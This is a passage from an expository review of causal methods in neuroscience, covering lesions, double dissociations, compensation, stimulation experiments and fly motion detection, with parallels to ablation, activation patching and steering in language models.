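When either of two pathways can produce the full response alone, silencing one at a time changes nothing. A researcher who does this concludes that neither pathway matters, even though silencing both would eliminate the response. The Shapley value, which Fakhar and Hilgetag used on their game-playing network, gives each pathway 0.5. This is the average of its effect when restored first, which raises the response from 0 to 1, and its effect when restored second, which changes nothing.

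The control of eye movements in primates comes close to this example. According to *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, the frontal eye field in the cortex and the superior colliculus in the midbrain each connect directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes. Permanently destroying either one causes only temporary deficits, while destroying both causes lasting ones. But if the two were redundant in the table's strict sense, losing one would cause no deficit even on the first day. The temporary deficit suggests compensation, in which the rest of the brain changes after the loss.

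### Double dissociation

Suppose that a patient with damage to area A can no longer read but can still do arithmetic. Reading might just be harder than arithmetic, so that damage anywhere would affect it first. A second patient, who has damage to area B and can read but not do arithmetic, rules out this explanation. Researchers call this pattern a double dissociation and have long treated it as the best evidence that two functions depend on different parts of the brain. *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* points out that the usual argument assumes that the mind consists of discrete components with specific functions, and that damage can affect one of them on its own.

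A double dissociation can also point to the wrong areas. Let area X do the computing for reading by passing on a signal s between 0 and 1. Its neurons have a threshold of 1, and area A supplies them with a steady excitation of 1:

output of X = max(0, s + supply − threshold)

With the supply, the output is max(0, s + 1 − 1) = s. Without it, the output is max(0, s − 1) = 0. If area Y does arithmetic and depends on B in the same way, silencing A abolishes only reading and silencing B abolishes only arithmetic. The result is a perfect double dissociation between A and B, although neither area performs either task.

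In *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions* (2000), Young, Hilgetag and Scannell looked for such errors in a simulation of the network that links the cortex with the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. They damaged parts of the network, calculated how much activity fell elsewhere, and applied each of the standard rules for inferring function from lesions. Every rule, including double dissociation, readily led them to assign functions to the wrong structures. The simulation shows that the rules are unreliable, but it doesn't show how often they have misled researchers studying real brains.

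The same three researchers had already reproduced some paradoxical effects of real lesions in *Models of paradoxical lesion effects and rules of inference* (1999). The 2000 paper returned to a simple network that reproduces one such effect, in which further damage restores an animal's ability to orient towards things. Here lesions did give detailed and reliable information about what each structure contributed, once the researchers had defined "function" mathematically and taken the connections into account. They considered knowledge of the wiring necessary but not sufficient for inferring function from lesions.

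### Sudden and permanent loss

A circuit that loses an input may recover by adjusting itself. In the reading example, lowering X's threshold from 1 to 0 restores its output to s, even though A is still silent. If the circuit adjusts this way, the effect of silencing A depends on how long the researcher waits before measuring it.

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, found this kind of difference in rats and songbirds. The rats had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and each had developed its own precise sequence of paw movements. The researchers already knew that rats keep this skill after losing their motor cortex. Yet when they injected muscimol into the motor cortex of five trained rats, performance collapsed, although the drug affected a far smaller volume than the lesions had. They later destroyed the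 motor cortex of one of these rats. Ten days later, with no practice in between, it performed the task as before.

Otchy and colleagues could also examine downstream effects in zebra finches, where an area called Nif excites another called HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the bird's song. Five birds sang normally when they resumed singing two days after losing Nif on both sides. Five others received muscimol in Nif and usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were as unstructured as a young bird's babbling or the song of a bird without HVC. Leakage into HVC could not explain this result, because the same dose had no effect when injected above Nif and closer to HVC.

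To watch the recovery, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of it, spontaneous activity in HVC dropped sharply and then returned over several hours. The song was reliably back to normal by the second day, and by the third the pattern of HVC activity differed from the original by no more than the normal drift in recordings. The researchers also simulated HVC as a chain of neurons that excite one another in turn. Without input from Nif, activity moved along the chain more slowly and often died out before the end, but lowering the neurons' thresholds restored the activity. The birds' songs had also slowed down and broken off early for a while. This supports the explanation, although the researchers could not exclude others.

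Neuroscientists call a part of a circuit permissive if the circuit needs its activity to work but gets no essential information from it, and instructive if it provides information or computation that is not available elsewhere. Which label applies depends on the behaviour as well as the part. Motor cortex seems permissive for performing the lever task, but rats need it to learn the task.

The size and duration of a disturbance may also matter. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, brief light pulses aimed at Nif's nerve endings in HVC did not alter the song of four birds. Normal behaviour also doesn't prove that a circuit has returned to its old state. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in songbirds' HVC. The birds' songs remained severely disrupted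 for 30–90 days and then recovered, but some of the activity in HVC was still abnormal. *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) reports that Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, was not surprised that temporary and permanent manipulations have different effects. He thinks the brain operates on several time scales, so any one manipulation may show only part of what is happening.

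### A decision area that monkeys can do without

A behaviour that survives silencing can be just as hard to interpret. *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates et al., 2016) studied two brain areas in monkeys that judged which way a pattern was moving and answered by looking at one of two targets. Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) respond to motion. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) gradually fire more or less while the monkey watches, as though they were adding up evidence.

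Katz and colleagues measured how well one neuron's activity predicts the monkey's choice when the stimulus is identical each time. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP, so LIP looked more closely involved in the decision. They then silenced each area with muscimol and fitted the monkeys' answers with

probability of choosing a target = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − α)))

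where x is the strength of motion towards that target, α is the monkey's bias and β is its sensitivity to motion. Silencing MT in six sessions reduced β by 68.5%. Silencing LIP in 21 sessions reduced it by 3.7%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change. For an unbiased monkey and a stimulus it normally judges correctly 88% of the time, the first reduction would lower accuracy to 65% and the second to 87%.

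A separate task showed that the drug had worked in LIP. When the monkeys could look at whichever target they liked, they chose the side opposite the silenced hemisphere less often. Katz and colleagues concluded that LIP's decision-related activity does not seem to be critical for these decisions and may reflect a secondary process. They looked for signs of compensation within and across sessions and found none, but allowed that other areas might be performing the same function in parallel.

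Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, silenced about one and a half times as much tissue as the earlier study and focused on the earliest trials. In the first 100 trials, all four of their monkeys were biased against the target opposite the silenced hemisphere. In sessions with a clear initial bias, the monkeys were right only about 60% of the time when that target was correct, compared with 80–100% for the other. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and was nearly gone after 500, even though the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened from session to session. A typical session in the earlier study lasted about 400 trials, so averaging over all of them could have diluted a short-lived effect.

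These results show that LIP can influence a decision that the monkey can also make without it. They give weaker support to the idea that LIP adds up the evidence. The main effect was a bias against one side, which could also arise if the monkey paid less attention to that side, and the effects on sensitivity were inconsistent. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that LIP in the other hemisphere represents the evidence for both options, so sensitivity could survive when only one hemisphere's LIP is silenced. Silencing LIP in both hemispheres at once would test this more directly.

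### Silencing both hemispheres

Researchers have done the two-sided experiment in a premotor area of the mouse. The mouse feels the position of a pole with its whiskers, waits, and then licks to the left or right. While it waits, activity in both hemispheres predicts which way it will lick. The plan could be stored in several ways, and each predicts a different set of results when researchers briefly silence one or both sides, or cut the fibres between them:

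| Where the brain holds the plan | One side silenced | Both sides silenced | Fibres cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| In each hemisphere, with no exchange | Lost on that side | Lost | Kept |
| In both jointly, with neither sufficient alone | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| In a third area that restores both | Restored | Restored | Kept |
| In each hemisphere, and each can restore the other | Restored | Lost | Kept |

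In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning* (2016), Li, Daie and colleagues silenced the area in 12 mice and cut the connecting fibres in another seven. Their results matched the last row. Silencing one side could not have shown this on its own, because a third area could also have restored the plan, but silencing both sides made that explanation unlikely.

The same group later found that this organization is not universal. In *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks* (2021), Chen, Kang and colleagues recorded from both hemispheres at once. On average, silencing one side lowered performance only from 83.9% to 77.3% correct. In some mice, each hemisphere kept the plan while the other was silent, but in others, silencing the left wiped out the plan on the right, while silencing the right had little effect on the left. In this second group, the plan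 did not recover after the left side was silenced. These mice had felt the pole with their right whiskers, which send signals to the left hemisphere, and the asymmetry was reversed in mice trained with the pole on the other side. An average over all the animals would therefore have misdescribed how some of their brains were organized.

### Ablation and self-repair in language models

A language model's weights don't change when a researcher ablates one of its parts, so the model cannot relearn a skill or slowly adjust its thresholds. Sudden and permanent loss therefore have the same effect unless the researcher trains the model further. But later layers can still respond to the loss within a single run, because they receive different activations.

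Researchers call this response self-repair, or the hydra effect, after a 2023 study. They often ablate attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which later components partly made up for ablated heads, by an amount that varied with the input. They compare this with the songbird experiments, because in both cases the measured effect reflects both the absence of the part and the reaction of the rest of the system.

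Rescaling can cause self-repair even when no other component takes over the ablated one's job. Many language models rescale their activations to a standard length before producing an output. Suppose that the components together contribute 15 units in the direction of the right answer and 8 units at right angles to it. The total length is √(15² + 8²) = 17, so after rescaling to a length of 1, the right answer gets 15/17 = 0.88. Suppose we then ablate a component that contributed 9 of the 15 units. The length falls to √(6² + 8²) = 10, and the right answer gets 6/10 = 0.60. If the activations were still divided by 17, it would get only 6/17 = 0.35. The change in scale therefore makes up almost half of the loss.

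Researchers can measure self-repair by running the ablation twice, once normally and once with everything downstream fixed at its original values. Here the score falls by 0.28 in the normal run and by 0.53 with the scale fixed. Self-repair accounts for the difference. Otchy and colleagues could not hold HVC at its normal activity while silencing Nif.

The result also depends on what replaces the missing activation. In the reading example, replacing what A supplies with zero eliminates X's output, but replacing it with its average of 1 changes nothing. The first replacement tests whether X needs A at all, and the second tests whether X needs A to vary across inputs. Silencing a brain area is like replacing its activity with zero, so it can't show whether other areas need that activity to vary or only need it to be present.

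Replacing a unit's activation with its average can also cause problems, because the unit may never take that value. A unit that is 0 on half of the inputs and 2 on the rest has an average of 1, and later layers may respond to a 1 in unusual ways. Copying the activation from another input gives the unit a value it does take, but the result depends on which input the researcher chose. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the results of activation patching vary with how researchers corrupt the input and how they score the output.

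### Combined ablations

Exact ablations are also easy to combine. For two components A and B, researchers can compare the loss from ablating both with the losses from ablating each alone:

interaction = loss(A and B) − loss(A) − loss(B)

For the pathways P and Q, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, which reveals the redundancy that single ablations miss. If the signal had to pass through both components in turn, the interaction would be 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. It is also 0 − 1 − 0 = −1 for the loop and its exciting input in the simplified version of Fakhar and Hilgetag's network, where removing the input repairs the damage from cutting the loop. Researchers therefore need the separate losses as well as the interaction to tell these two cases apart.

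The number of combinations to test grows quickly with their size. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. If three heads could each do a job alone, ablating any two would not reveal their role, because the third would still do the job. Researchers can sample larger combinations, as Fakhar and Hilgetag did, but a sample may miss a rare one that matters.

Redundancy can also cause a search for circuits to miss a pathway. P alone has a faithfulness of 1, and so does Q alone, so a search for the smallest circuit that preserves the response will return one and leave out the other. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and recommends more targeted interventions. One such intervention is to ablate the circuit the search found and leave the rest of the model intact. If the response survives, another pathway must be able to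 produce it.

Researchers need a different kind of test to find out how P or Q transforms the signal. Hu and colleagues want them to state what operation a component performs, then predict which later activations should change when they ablate it, how those should change, and which should stay the same.

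## Stimulating parts of a circuit

Researchers can also activate part of a circuit instead of silencing it. If the behaviour follows, the activity was sufficient to produce it. Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu (2014), in *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, consider this an essential part of showing that a process underlies a phenomenon. Researchers also have to record the two occurring together and show that the phenomenon fails when they silence the process. Stimulating the process then has to recreate the phenomenon.

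A stimulation experiment shows that some activity is sufficient to produce a behaviour while the rest of the brain is in a suitable state, but the behaviour may normally arise in another way. For example, a thief can start an old car by connecting two wires if there is fuel in the tank, but the owner starts it with a key.

### Motion and faces

The best-known stimulation experiment targeted MT, the motion area that Katz and colleagues later silenced. In *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) describe how monkeys watched a cloud of dots, some moving in one direction and the rest at random, then reported the direction by looking at one of two lights. Neighbouring neurons in MT prefer similar directions, so a weak current from one electrode mostly activates neurons with the same preference. On a random half of the trials, the researchers applied 10-microamp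 pulses, 200 a second, for as long as the dots were visible.

Stimulation had a significant effect at 30 of 62 sites in three monkeys. At 29 of those 30, it made the monkeys choose the neurons' preferred direction more often. If the current had been equally likely to push choices either way, a result this lopsided would occur about once in 35 million tries.

In the formula that Katz and colleagues fitted to their monkeys' answers, stimulation changes the bias α, whereas silencing MT reduced the sensitivity β. Newsome and colleagues found that stimulating one site shifted the choices as much as making another 7.7% of the dots move in the preferred direction. At another site, the figure was 20.1%. These effects are large, since in one recording session a monkey needed only 6.1% of the dots to move in the same direction to answer correctly 82% of the time.

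The monkeys answered with eye movements, but the current probably didn't just trigger those movements, because the required movements varied widely between experiments and had no consistent relation to the direction of motion. In one case, two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart preferred opposite directions, and stimulating them biased the choices in opposite directions. The effect mostly disappeared when the dots were outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons cover. The activity was therefore enough to change a judgment about dots in that place, but not to make the monkey report motion wherever it looked.

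Newsome and colleagues' recordings and lesions also implicated MT, so there is a strong case that the monkeys used it in this task. They had deliberately chosen dots that drive MT strongly and give other mechanisms little information, and they pointed out that other kinds of motion perception may not depend on MT.

Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006), in *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization*, applied the same logic to faces. Two monkeys judged whether noisy pictures showed a face while the researchers stimulated an area involved in recognising objects. Stimulation pushed the choices towards "face" at 19 of 31 sites whose neurons preferred faces, but at only one of 55 other sites, which had narrowly missed the threshold for counting as face-selective. More selective sites had larger effects when stimulation came 50 to 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared,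 but not in the first 50 milliseconds, before visual signals normally reach the area.

Human patients can describe what stimulation does to their perception. In *Electrical Stimulation of the Left and Right Human Fusiform Gyrus*, Rangarajan, Hermes and colleagues (2014) studied ten people with epilepsy who had electrodes on the fusiform gyrus for medical reasons, five on each side. Recordings showed strongly face-selective sites in both hemispheres. All five patients with electrodes on the right reported that faces changed during stimulation, and one told the examiner, "You just turned into somebody else." Those with electrodes on the left saw sparkles or moving lights, or nothing unusual, but their perception of faces did not change. On the right, the current distorted real faces instead of producing new ones, so it may have disrupted normal activity as much as imitated it. In *Fast temporal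 dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, Schrouff, Raccah and colleagues (2020) found in eight patients that only stimulation towards the back of the fusiform face areas seemed to affect face perception. Recordings alone would not have revealed this difference or the one between the hemispheres.

### Memories and chosen neurons in mice

The neurons active during a particular experience are scattered among others, so an electrode is of little use for stimulating them. Ramirez and colleagues instead used mice in which recently active neurons make a light-sensitive protein. A drug in the food blocks production of the protein, so the researchers stopped the drug before an experience and resumed it straight afterwards. They used this method to label neurons in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, while the mice received foot shocks in a box. About 6% of dentate gyrus cells become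 active in such a session. When the researchers put the mice in a different box the next day and shone light on the labelled cells, the mice froze in fear.

Light did not cause freezing in mice that had been in the box without being shocked, or in mice whose labelled cells lacked the light-sensitive protein. It also had no effect when the cells had been labelled in a harmless box, even though the mice had since learned to fear another one. Activating an arbitrary 6% of the dentate gyrus is therefore not enough to make a mouse freeze.

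*Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus* labelled cells while mice were in one box, then reactivated those cells while the mice received shocks in another. The mice later froze in the first box, where they had never received a shock. This false memory activated similar downstream regions to a natural one, which suggests it used much the same route. But stimulation can also produce recall that no longer happens naturally. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (2026) lists a study in which stimulating the dentate gyrus of adult mice recovered forgotten memories from infancy.

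Researchers have also activated chosen neurons in the mouse's visual cortex, where neurons that prefer different angles sit side by side. According to *Advantages, Pitfalls, and Developments of All Optical Interrogation Strategies of Microcircuits*, mice can detect when only about a dozen cells are stimulated. Abdeladim and colleagues activated groups of neurons that preferred the same angle, without showing the mouse a visual stimulus. A classifier trained only on responses to real gratings could also classify this artificial activity, so the two kinds of activity were similar, at least in the features the classifier used.

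### When stimulation misleads

Stimulating a part can produce a behaviour that the part does not normally control. Suppose that

behaviour = max(0, a − b + c)

and that a and b always rise and fall together in normal activity. They cancel out, so only c matters.

| Condition | a | b | c | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Normal | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
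| Normal | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| a stimulated | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a silenced | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Stimulating *a* produces the behaviour and silencing *a* abolishes it, so a researcher would conclude that *a* is sufficient and necessary for the behaviour. Yet normal changes in *a* have no effect. Both experiments put the circuit into a state it never enters on its own. Replaying a normal pattern, in which *a* and *b* rise together, would have given the right answer.

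Electrical stimulation is especially likely to create unnatural states, because each pulse makes many neurons fire at once. It also excites axons, the fibres that carry spikes, including those that only pass by the electrode. Cicmil and Krug (2015), in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, note that a single axon in V1 can be 8 millimetres long, so the current may affect distant cells. They also report that raising the current in MT from 10 to 80 microamps eliminated the bias towards the preferred direction and made the monkeys worse at the task overall. The stronger current probably added noise and may have spread beyond the chosen neurons.

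Stimulating a region can also affect perception that does not normally involve that region. Neuroscience News' *Altered Perceptions* quotes the abstract of a 2017 study in which Sebastian Moeller and colleagues stimulated a face-selective region in monkeys. This altered the monkeys' perception of some objects with face-like shapes, such as apples, and even of certain objects that did not activate the region.

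Training can also make activity sufficient for a behavior. Cicmil and Krug report that monkeys need thousands of trials to learn to detect weak stimulation in visual areas beyond V1. In one experiment, monkeys that learned to detect stimulation of a site in V1 became worse at detecting real visual stimuli in the corresponding part of the visual field. Retraining them on real stimuli improved their visual detection again but made them worse at detecting the stimulation. The artificial activity evidently differed enough from natural activity that the circuit had to adapt to it.

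Optogenetics avoids some of these problems because researchers can restrict it to chosen cells, but the effects still spread to other cells. *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex* (2026) reports that stimulating one neuron at a time in the visual cortex of awake mice caused widespread excitation among the surrounding neurons. In *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* (2025), researchers stimulated groups of neurons with the same preferred angle. Depending on the size of the group, the response of the rest of the population shifted toward its usual response to that angle or to the opposite one.

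A faithful replay needs the right timing as well as the right cells. Earlier studies triggered recall with 20 flashes a second in the dentate gyrus, but found that 4 a second worked better in the prefrontal cortex and in another part of the hippocampus. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* therefore also tried frequencies based on each region's natural firing rates. Replaying a whole pattern keeps the circuit in a familiar state but does not show which cells in the pattern matter, while stimulating one cell isolates its contribution at the risk of creating a state that never occurs naturally.

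### Testing fitted models with perturbations

Unnatural states help distinguish circuits that behave alike under normal conditions. Neuroscientists often fit recurrent networks to recordings, with one unit for each recorded neuron, and hope the network works like the brain. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such networks could predict the effects of perturbations they had not been trained on.

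They began with two simulated circuits, each with 500 spiking neurons divided between areas A and B. B sent signals back to A in only one of the circuits, but the neurons' average activity was almost identical in both. The team then fitted two types of network to each circuit. The standard type could have excitatory or inhibitory connections between any two units. The biologically constrained type had spiking neurons, each either excitatory or inhibitory, and its inhibitory neurons could connect only to neurons in their own area. Its training also favoured sparse connections between areas.

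The researchers then activated or silenced B and compared what happened in A. Lower numbers are better, and where there are two, the circuit without feedback comes first:

| | Standard networks | Constrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from normal activity | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.19, 0.18 |
| Distance from perturbed activity | 1.15, 1.22 | 0.25, 0.28 |
| Average error in predicted change in how often A becomes active | 48.5 percentage points | 7 percentage points |

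The standard networks fitted normal activity slightly better but predicted the perturbations badly. In them, silencing B made A active on every trial, whereas in the simulated circuits it changed the share of trials with A active by at most 3 percentage points. This is probably because the researchers silenced B by driving its inhibitory neurons, as neuroscientists often do with light. In the simulated circuits these neurons affected only B, but a standard network could connect them directly to A, and fitting normal activity did not prevent this. When the team removed one constraint at a time, fixed signs and local inhibition mattered most, while spiking made no significant difference.

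The constrained networks' advantage was smaller on data from real brains. Sourmpis and colleagues fitted networks to 1,500 neurons from six areas in mice that licked for water after feeling a whisker move, then predicted how silencing each area would change how often the mice licked. The standard networks again fitted normal activity better, but their predictions were off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 16 for the constrained ones. This comparison used only three to six networks of each type, and it tested only predictions of licking because the experimenters had not recorded neurons during the silencing. The constrained networks also underestimated the effects of silencing three of the six areas.

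A good fit to normal activity is therefore poor evidence that a model has the right connections. Adding biological detail does not necessarily solve this problem, since the constraints that helped most described the cells and connections that the light acted on. The researchers suspect that spiking would matter more for perturbations that depend on precise timing.

### Steering language models

The closest equivalent of stimulation in a language model is steering, in which researchers add a feature's direction to the activations as the model runs:

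new activations = old activations + s × d

Here d is the direction, with length 1, and s is the strength. For example, adding the refusal direction can make a chatbot refuse harmless requests. Unlike a probe, this shows that later layers respond to the direction in a way that produces refusals, at that strength and on those prompts. It is weaker evidence that the model normally uses this direction to decide whether to refuse. In the example with a, b and c, adding to a alone would be enough to steer the behaviour.

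Steering along one direction can change behaviour by also moving activations along a related direction. Joad and colleagues' refusal directions typically overlapped enough that adding 10 units of one also adds 4 to 6 units along another, and the second may be what changes the behaviour.

Strong steering can also weaken the other information in a model's activations. Suppose the original activations have a length of 10 and a researcher adds 30 units at right angles to them. The total length becomes √(10² + 30²) = 31.6. If the model then rescales its activations to a length of 1, the original part shrinks to 10/31.6 = 0.32, less than a third of what it would be without steering. A chatbot might then refuse because too little information about the request remains, much as the monkeys' judgments deteriorated at 80 microamps.

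A researcher can check for this by adding a random direction of the same length. This serves the same purpose as the 55 less selective sites in Afraz and colleagues' experiment. If the random direction also causes refusals, the effect is not specific to the feature. Keeping s within the range that the direction reaches on ordinary text also helps, but it does not guarantee a natural state. In the example above, a = 2 is a normal value, but not when b = 1.

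Even if steering with d has a specific effect, d may not be one of the model's own units of computation. Hu and colleagues cite 2026 work in which separately trained sparse autoencoders found different individual features in largely the same subspace. Several directions in such a subspace might all steer the model successfully.

With activation patching, researchers can reproduce a natural state exactly by copying a whole layer's activations from another run, but the model then continues as it did in that run. Copying only one component isolates its contribution but can create an impossible combination of activations, as copying h₂ did in the small adding network. Researchers can look for such side effects by comparing the later activations in a steered run with those on prompts that activate the feature naturally. If the two differ, they can hold individual later components at their unsteered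 values to find which ones the effect depends on.

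## Fly motion detection: from an equation to identified cells

Neuroscientists have probably come closest to fully explaining a neural circuit in the fly's visual system. They have traced a short equation for detecting motion to particular types of cell and, in one case, to a particular channel in a cell's membrane. A single photoreceptor responds the same way whether a bar passes it from the left or the right, so the fly has to compare neighbouring photoreceptors over time to detect the direction. The biologist Bernhard Hassenstein and the physicist Werner Reichardt published a model of this comparison in 1956, more than fifty years before anyone recorded from the neurons that carry it out.

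### A beetle on a globe

They based the model on the behaviour of the beetle *Chlorophanus*, which turns to follow its surroundings when they move. The researchers glued the beetle to a rod, so it could not move its body, head or eyes relative to the scene, and put a ribbed globe under its feet (Poggio and Geiger, *Werner Reichardt*, 2011). As the beetle walked, the globe turned and presented one Y-shaped fork after another. The beetle's choices between left and right showed how strongly it was trying to turn.

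The model has two inputs, L and R, that register changes in brightness at neighbouring points. One half of the detector delays the signal from L and multiplies it by the current signal from R. The other half is a mirror image, which delays R and multiplies it by L. The detector then subtracts one product from the other:

output = L′ × R − L × R′

Here a prime marks a delayed signal. Suppose that a pulse of light takes one time step to travel between the inputs, and that the delay is also one step:

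| Pulse moves | Time | L | R | L′ | R′ | L′ × R | L × R′ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

When the pulse moves right, the delayed signal from L arrives at the same time as the signal from R, and the output is positive. When the pulse moves left, the output is negative. If both inputs brighten together and stay bright, the two products are equal and cancel.

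A dark pulse counts as −1, and since −1 × −1 = 1, it gives the same answer as a light one. But if the pulse changes from light to dark on the way, the product is 1 × −1 = −1, so the model predicts that the animal will see motion in the wrong direction. This illusion, called reverse-phi, does occur in a wide range of animals, from invertebrates to humans (Leonhardt, Meier and colleagues, 2017, *Neural mechanisms underlying sensitivity to reverse-phi motion in the fly*).

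### The wrong speedometer

The model makes another odd prediction, about speed. Suppose that a pattern of smooth stripes moves right at v degrees per second and repeats every λ degrees. Then f = v/λ stripes pass each input per second, which is the pattern's temporal frequency. If the inputs are Δ degrees apart, they receive

L = sin(2πft)

R = sin(2πft − 2πΔ/λ)

The product of two such waves averages to half the cosine of the difference between their phases. With a delay of τ seconds, this gives

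average of L′ × R = ½ cos(2πfτ − 2πΔ/λ)

average of L × R′ = ½ cos(2πfτ + 2πΔ/λ)

and subtracting one from the other leaves

average output = sin(2πΔ/λ) × sin(2πfτ)

Speed affects this result only through f. The response first peaks at f = 1/(4τ) whatever the width of the stripes, which is 5 stripes per second for a delay of 50 milliseconds. The detector therefore responds best at 100 degrees per second if the stripes repeat every 20 degrees, and at 200 degrees per second if they repeat every 40. The standard version of the model delays the signal with a filter that also smooths it. This replaces sin(2πfτ) with 2πfτ / (1 + (2πfτ)²), which has a single peak at f = 1/(2πτ), where τ is now the filter's time constant.

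The model's response depends on temporal frequency rather than on speed alone. An engineer would not design a speed sensor with this error, so it is impressive that animals share it. Clark and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation*, report that behaviour and neural responses in several species depend on temporal frequency as the model predicts. They add that correlators may estimate speed better in natural scenes, which contain a mixture of stripe widths.

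These results are strong evidence for the equation but weak evidence for a circuit that multiplies. The motion energy model, for example, adds signals and squares the sums. In a simple form, its output is

(L′ + R)² − (L + R′)² = 2(L′ × R − L × R′) + (L′² + R² − L² − R′²)

If both inputs receive the same moving pattern, the squares in the last bracket cancel on average, leaving twice the correlator's output, so measurements of average turning cannot distinguish the two models.

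Horace Barlow and William Levick proposed a different mechanism in 1965 to explain recordings from the rabbit's retina. Their detector suppresses the response to motion in the opposite direction instead of amplifying the response to motion in the preferred one. A detector for rightward motion passes on the signal from L unless a delayed signal from R arrives at the same time and blocks it. A pulse moving right reaches L first, so the signal from R arrives too late to block the signal from L, while a pulse moving left reaches R first, so the delayed signal arrives in time.

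Researchers can distinguish the two mechanisms by flashing two neighbouring points one after the other. If the response to the second flash is larger than the response to that flash alone, the circuit amplifies, and if it is smaller, the circuit suppresses. But this test requires recordings from the neurons that first compute direction, and for decades nobody knew which neurons those were.

### Finding the cells

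In the 1970s, researchers identified large neurons, called tangential cells, in the fly's lobula plate, a late stage of its visual system. Their voltage rises for motion in one direction and falls for motion in the other. Borst, Haag and Mauss (2019), in *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion*, review how well these cells match the correlator's predictions, including the dependence on temporal frequency. But each tangential cell covers a large part of the visual field, so it must combine the outputs of many local detectors. *The computation of directional selectivity in the Drosophila OFF motion pathway* points out that models fitted to behaviour and to such downstream cells were under-constrained, because the data did not come from the neurons that compute direction.

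Anatomists had already drawn most of the candidate cells, including T4 and T5, which appear in drawings from 1915. These cells were too small for the electrodes of the time. Researchers made progress when genetic tools let them silence, stimulate or image a single cell type in the fruit fly.

Researchers first used these tools to block L1 and L2, two cell types near the photoreceptors. Blocking L1 weakened the tangential cells' response to brightening, and blocking L2 weakened their response to darkening. The fly therefore sends brightening (ON) and darkening (OFF) signals along separate pathways, while the original model multiplies signals of either sign in one place. Leonhardt and colleagues traced reverse-phi, an illusion that had seemed to support the original arrangement, to T4 and T5, which respond to certain combinations of ON and OFF signals. Borst and colleagues describe later recordings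 showing that these combinations don't follow the rules of multiplication.

In 2013, calcium imaging showed that T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones. Each type has four subtypes, which prefer motion up, down, forwards or backwards and send their signals to separate layers of the lobula plate. None of the input cells tested so far prefers a direction, so this preference first appears in T4 and T5. *Population morphology implies a common developmental blueprint for Drosophila motion detectors* (Drummond, Zhao and Borst, 2026) reports about 6,000 of these cells on each side of the brain.

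Blocking T4 abolished both the tangential cells' responses to bright edges and the fly's turning in response to them, and blocking T5 did the same for dark edges. With both blocked, the tangential cells lost all response to motion. This double dissociation is much more convincing than those in Young and colleagues' simulated lesions, because recordings also show what the blocked cells normally do.

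The fly also performs the model's subtraction, though it does so differently. Blocking T4 and T5 removed both the excitation and the inhibition of the tangential cells, and activating them with light excited the tangential cells and then inhibited them. The researchers therefore predicted an inhibitory cell that carries signals between neighbouring layers, which represent opposite directions. They found such cells and named them LPi. When they silenced LPi cells, the tangential cells still responded normally to motion in their preferred direction, but their voltage no longer dropped for motion in the opposite direction.

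The subtraction helps tangential cells recognise patterns of motion across the whole visual field. Without LPi cells, tangential cells responded indiscriminately to scenes that contained opposite directions of motion, such as the expanding pattern a fly sees as it moves forward. Researchers had assumed that the subtraction corrected for detectors that respond too much to the wrong direction, but T4 and T5 hardly need this correction.

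### Three inputs instead of two

Both classic models compare signals from two points, but an electron-microscope map of seven neighbouring columns showed that T4 and T5 receive signals from at least three points in a row. Mi9 cells connect to T4 on the side that an edge moving in the preferred direction reaches first. Mi1 and Tm3 connect in the middle, and Mi4, C3 and CT1 connect on the far side. T5 has a similar arrangement with different cells. Recordings showed that the middle inputs are fast and most of the side inputs are slow, which provides the delays.

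Haag, Arenz and colleagues (2016), in *Complementary mechanisms create direction selectivity in the fly*, had already used the two-flash test on T4. They sent light through a telescope to single columns of the fly's eye. On the side that preferred motion reaches first, one flash amplified the response to the next, as in the correlator. On the opposite side, it suppressed the response, as Barlow and Levick had proposed. Haag, Mishra and Borst (2017), in *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons*, found the same combination in all four subtypes of both T4 and T5. In simplified form, the detector computes

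output = A′ × B / (c + C′)

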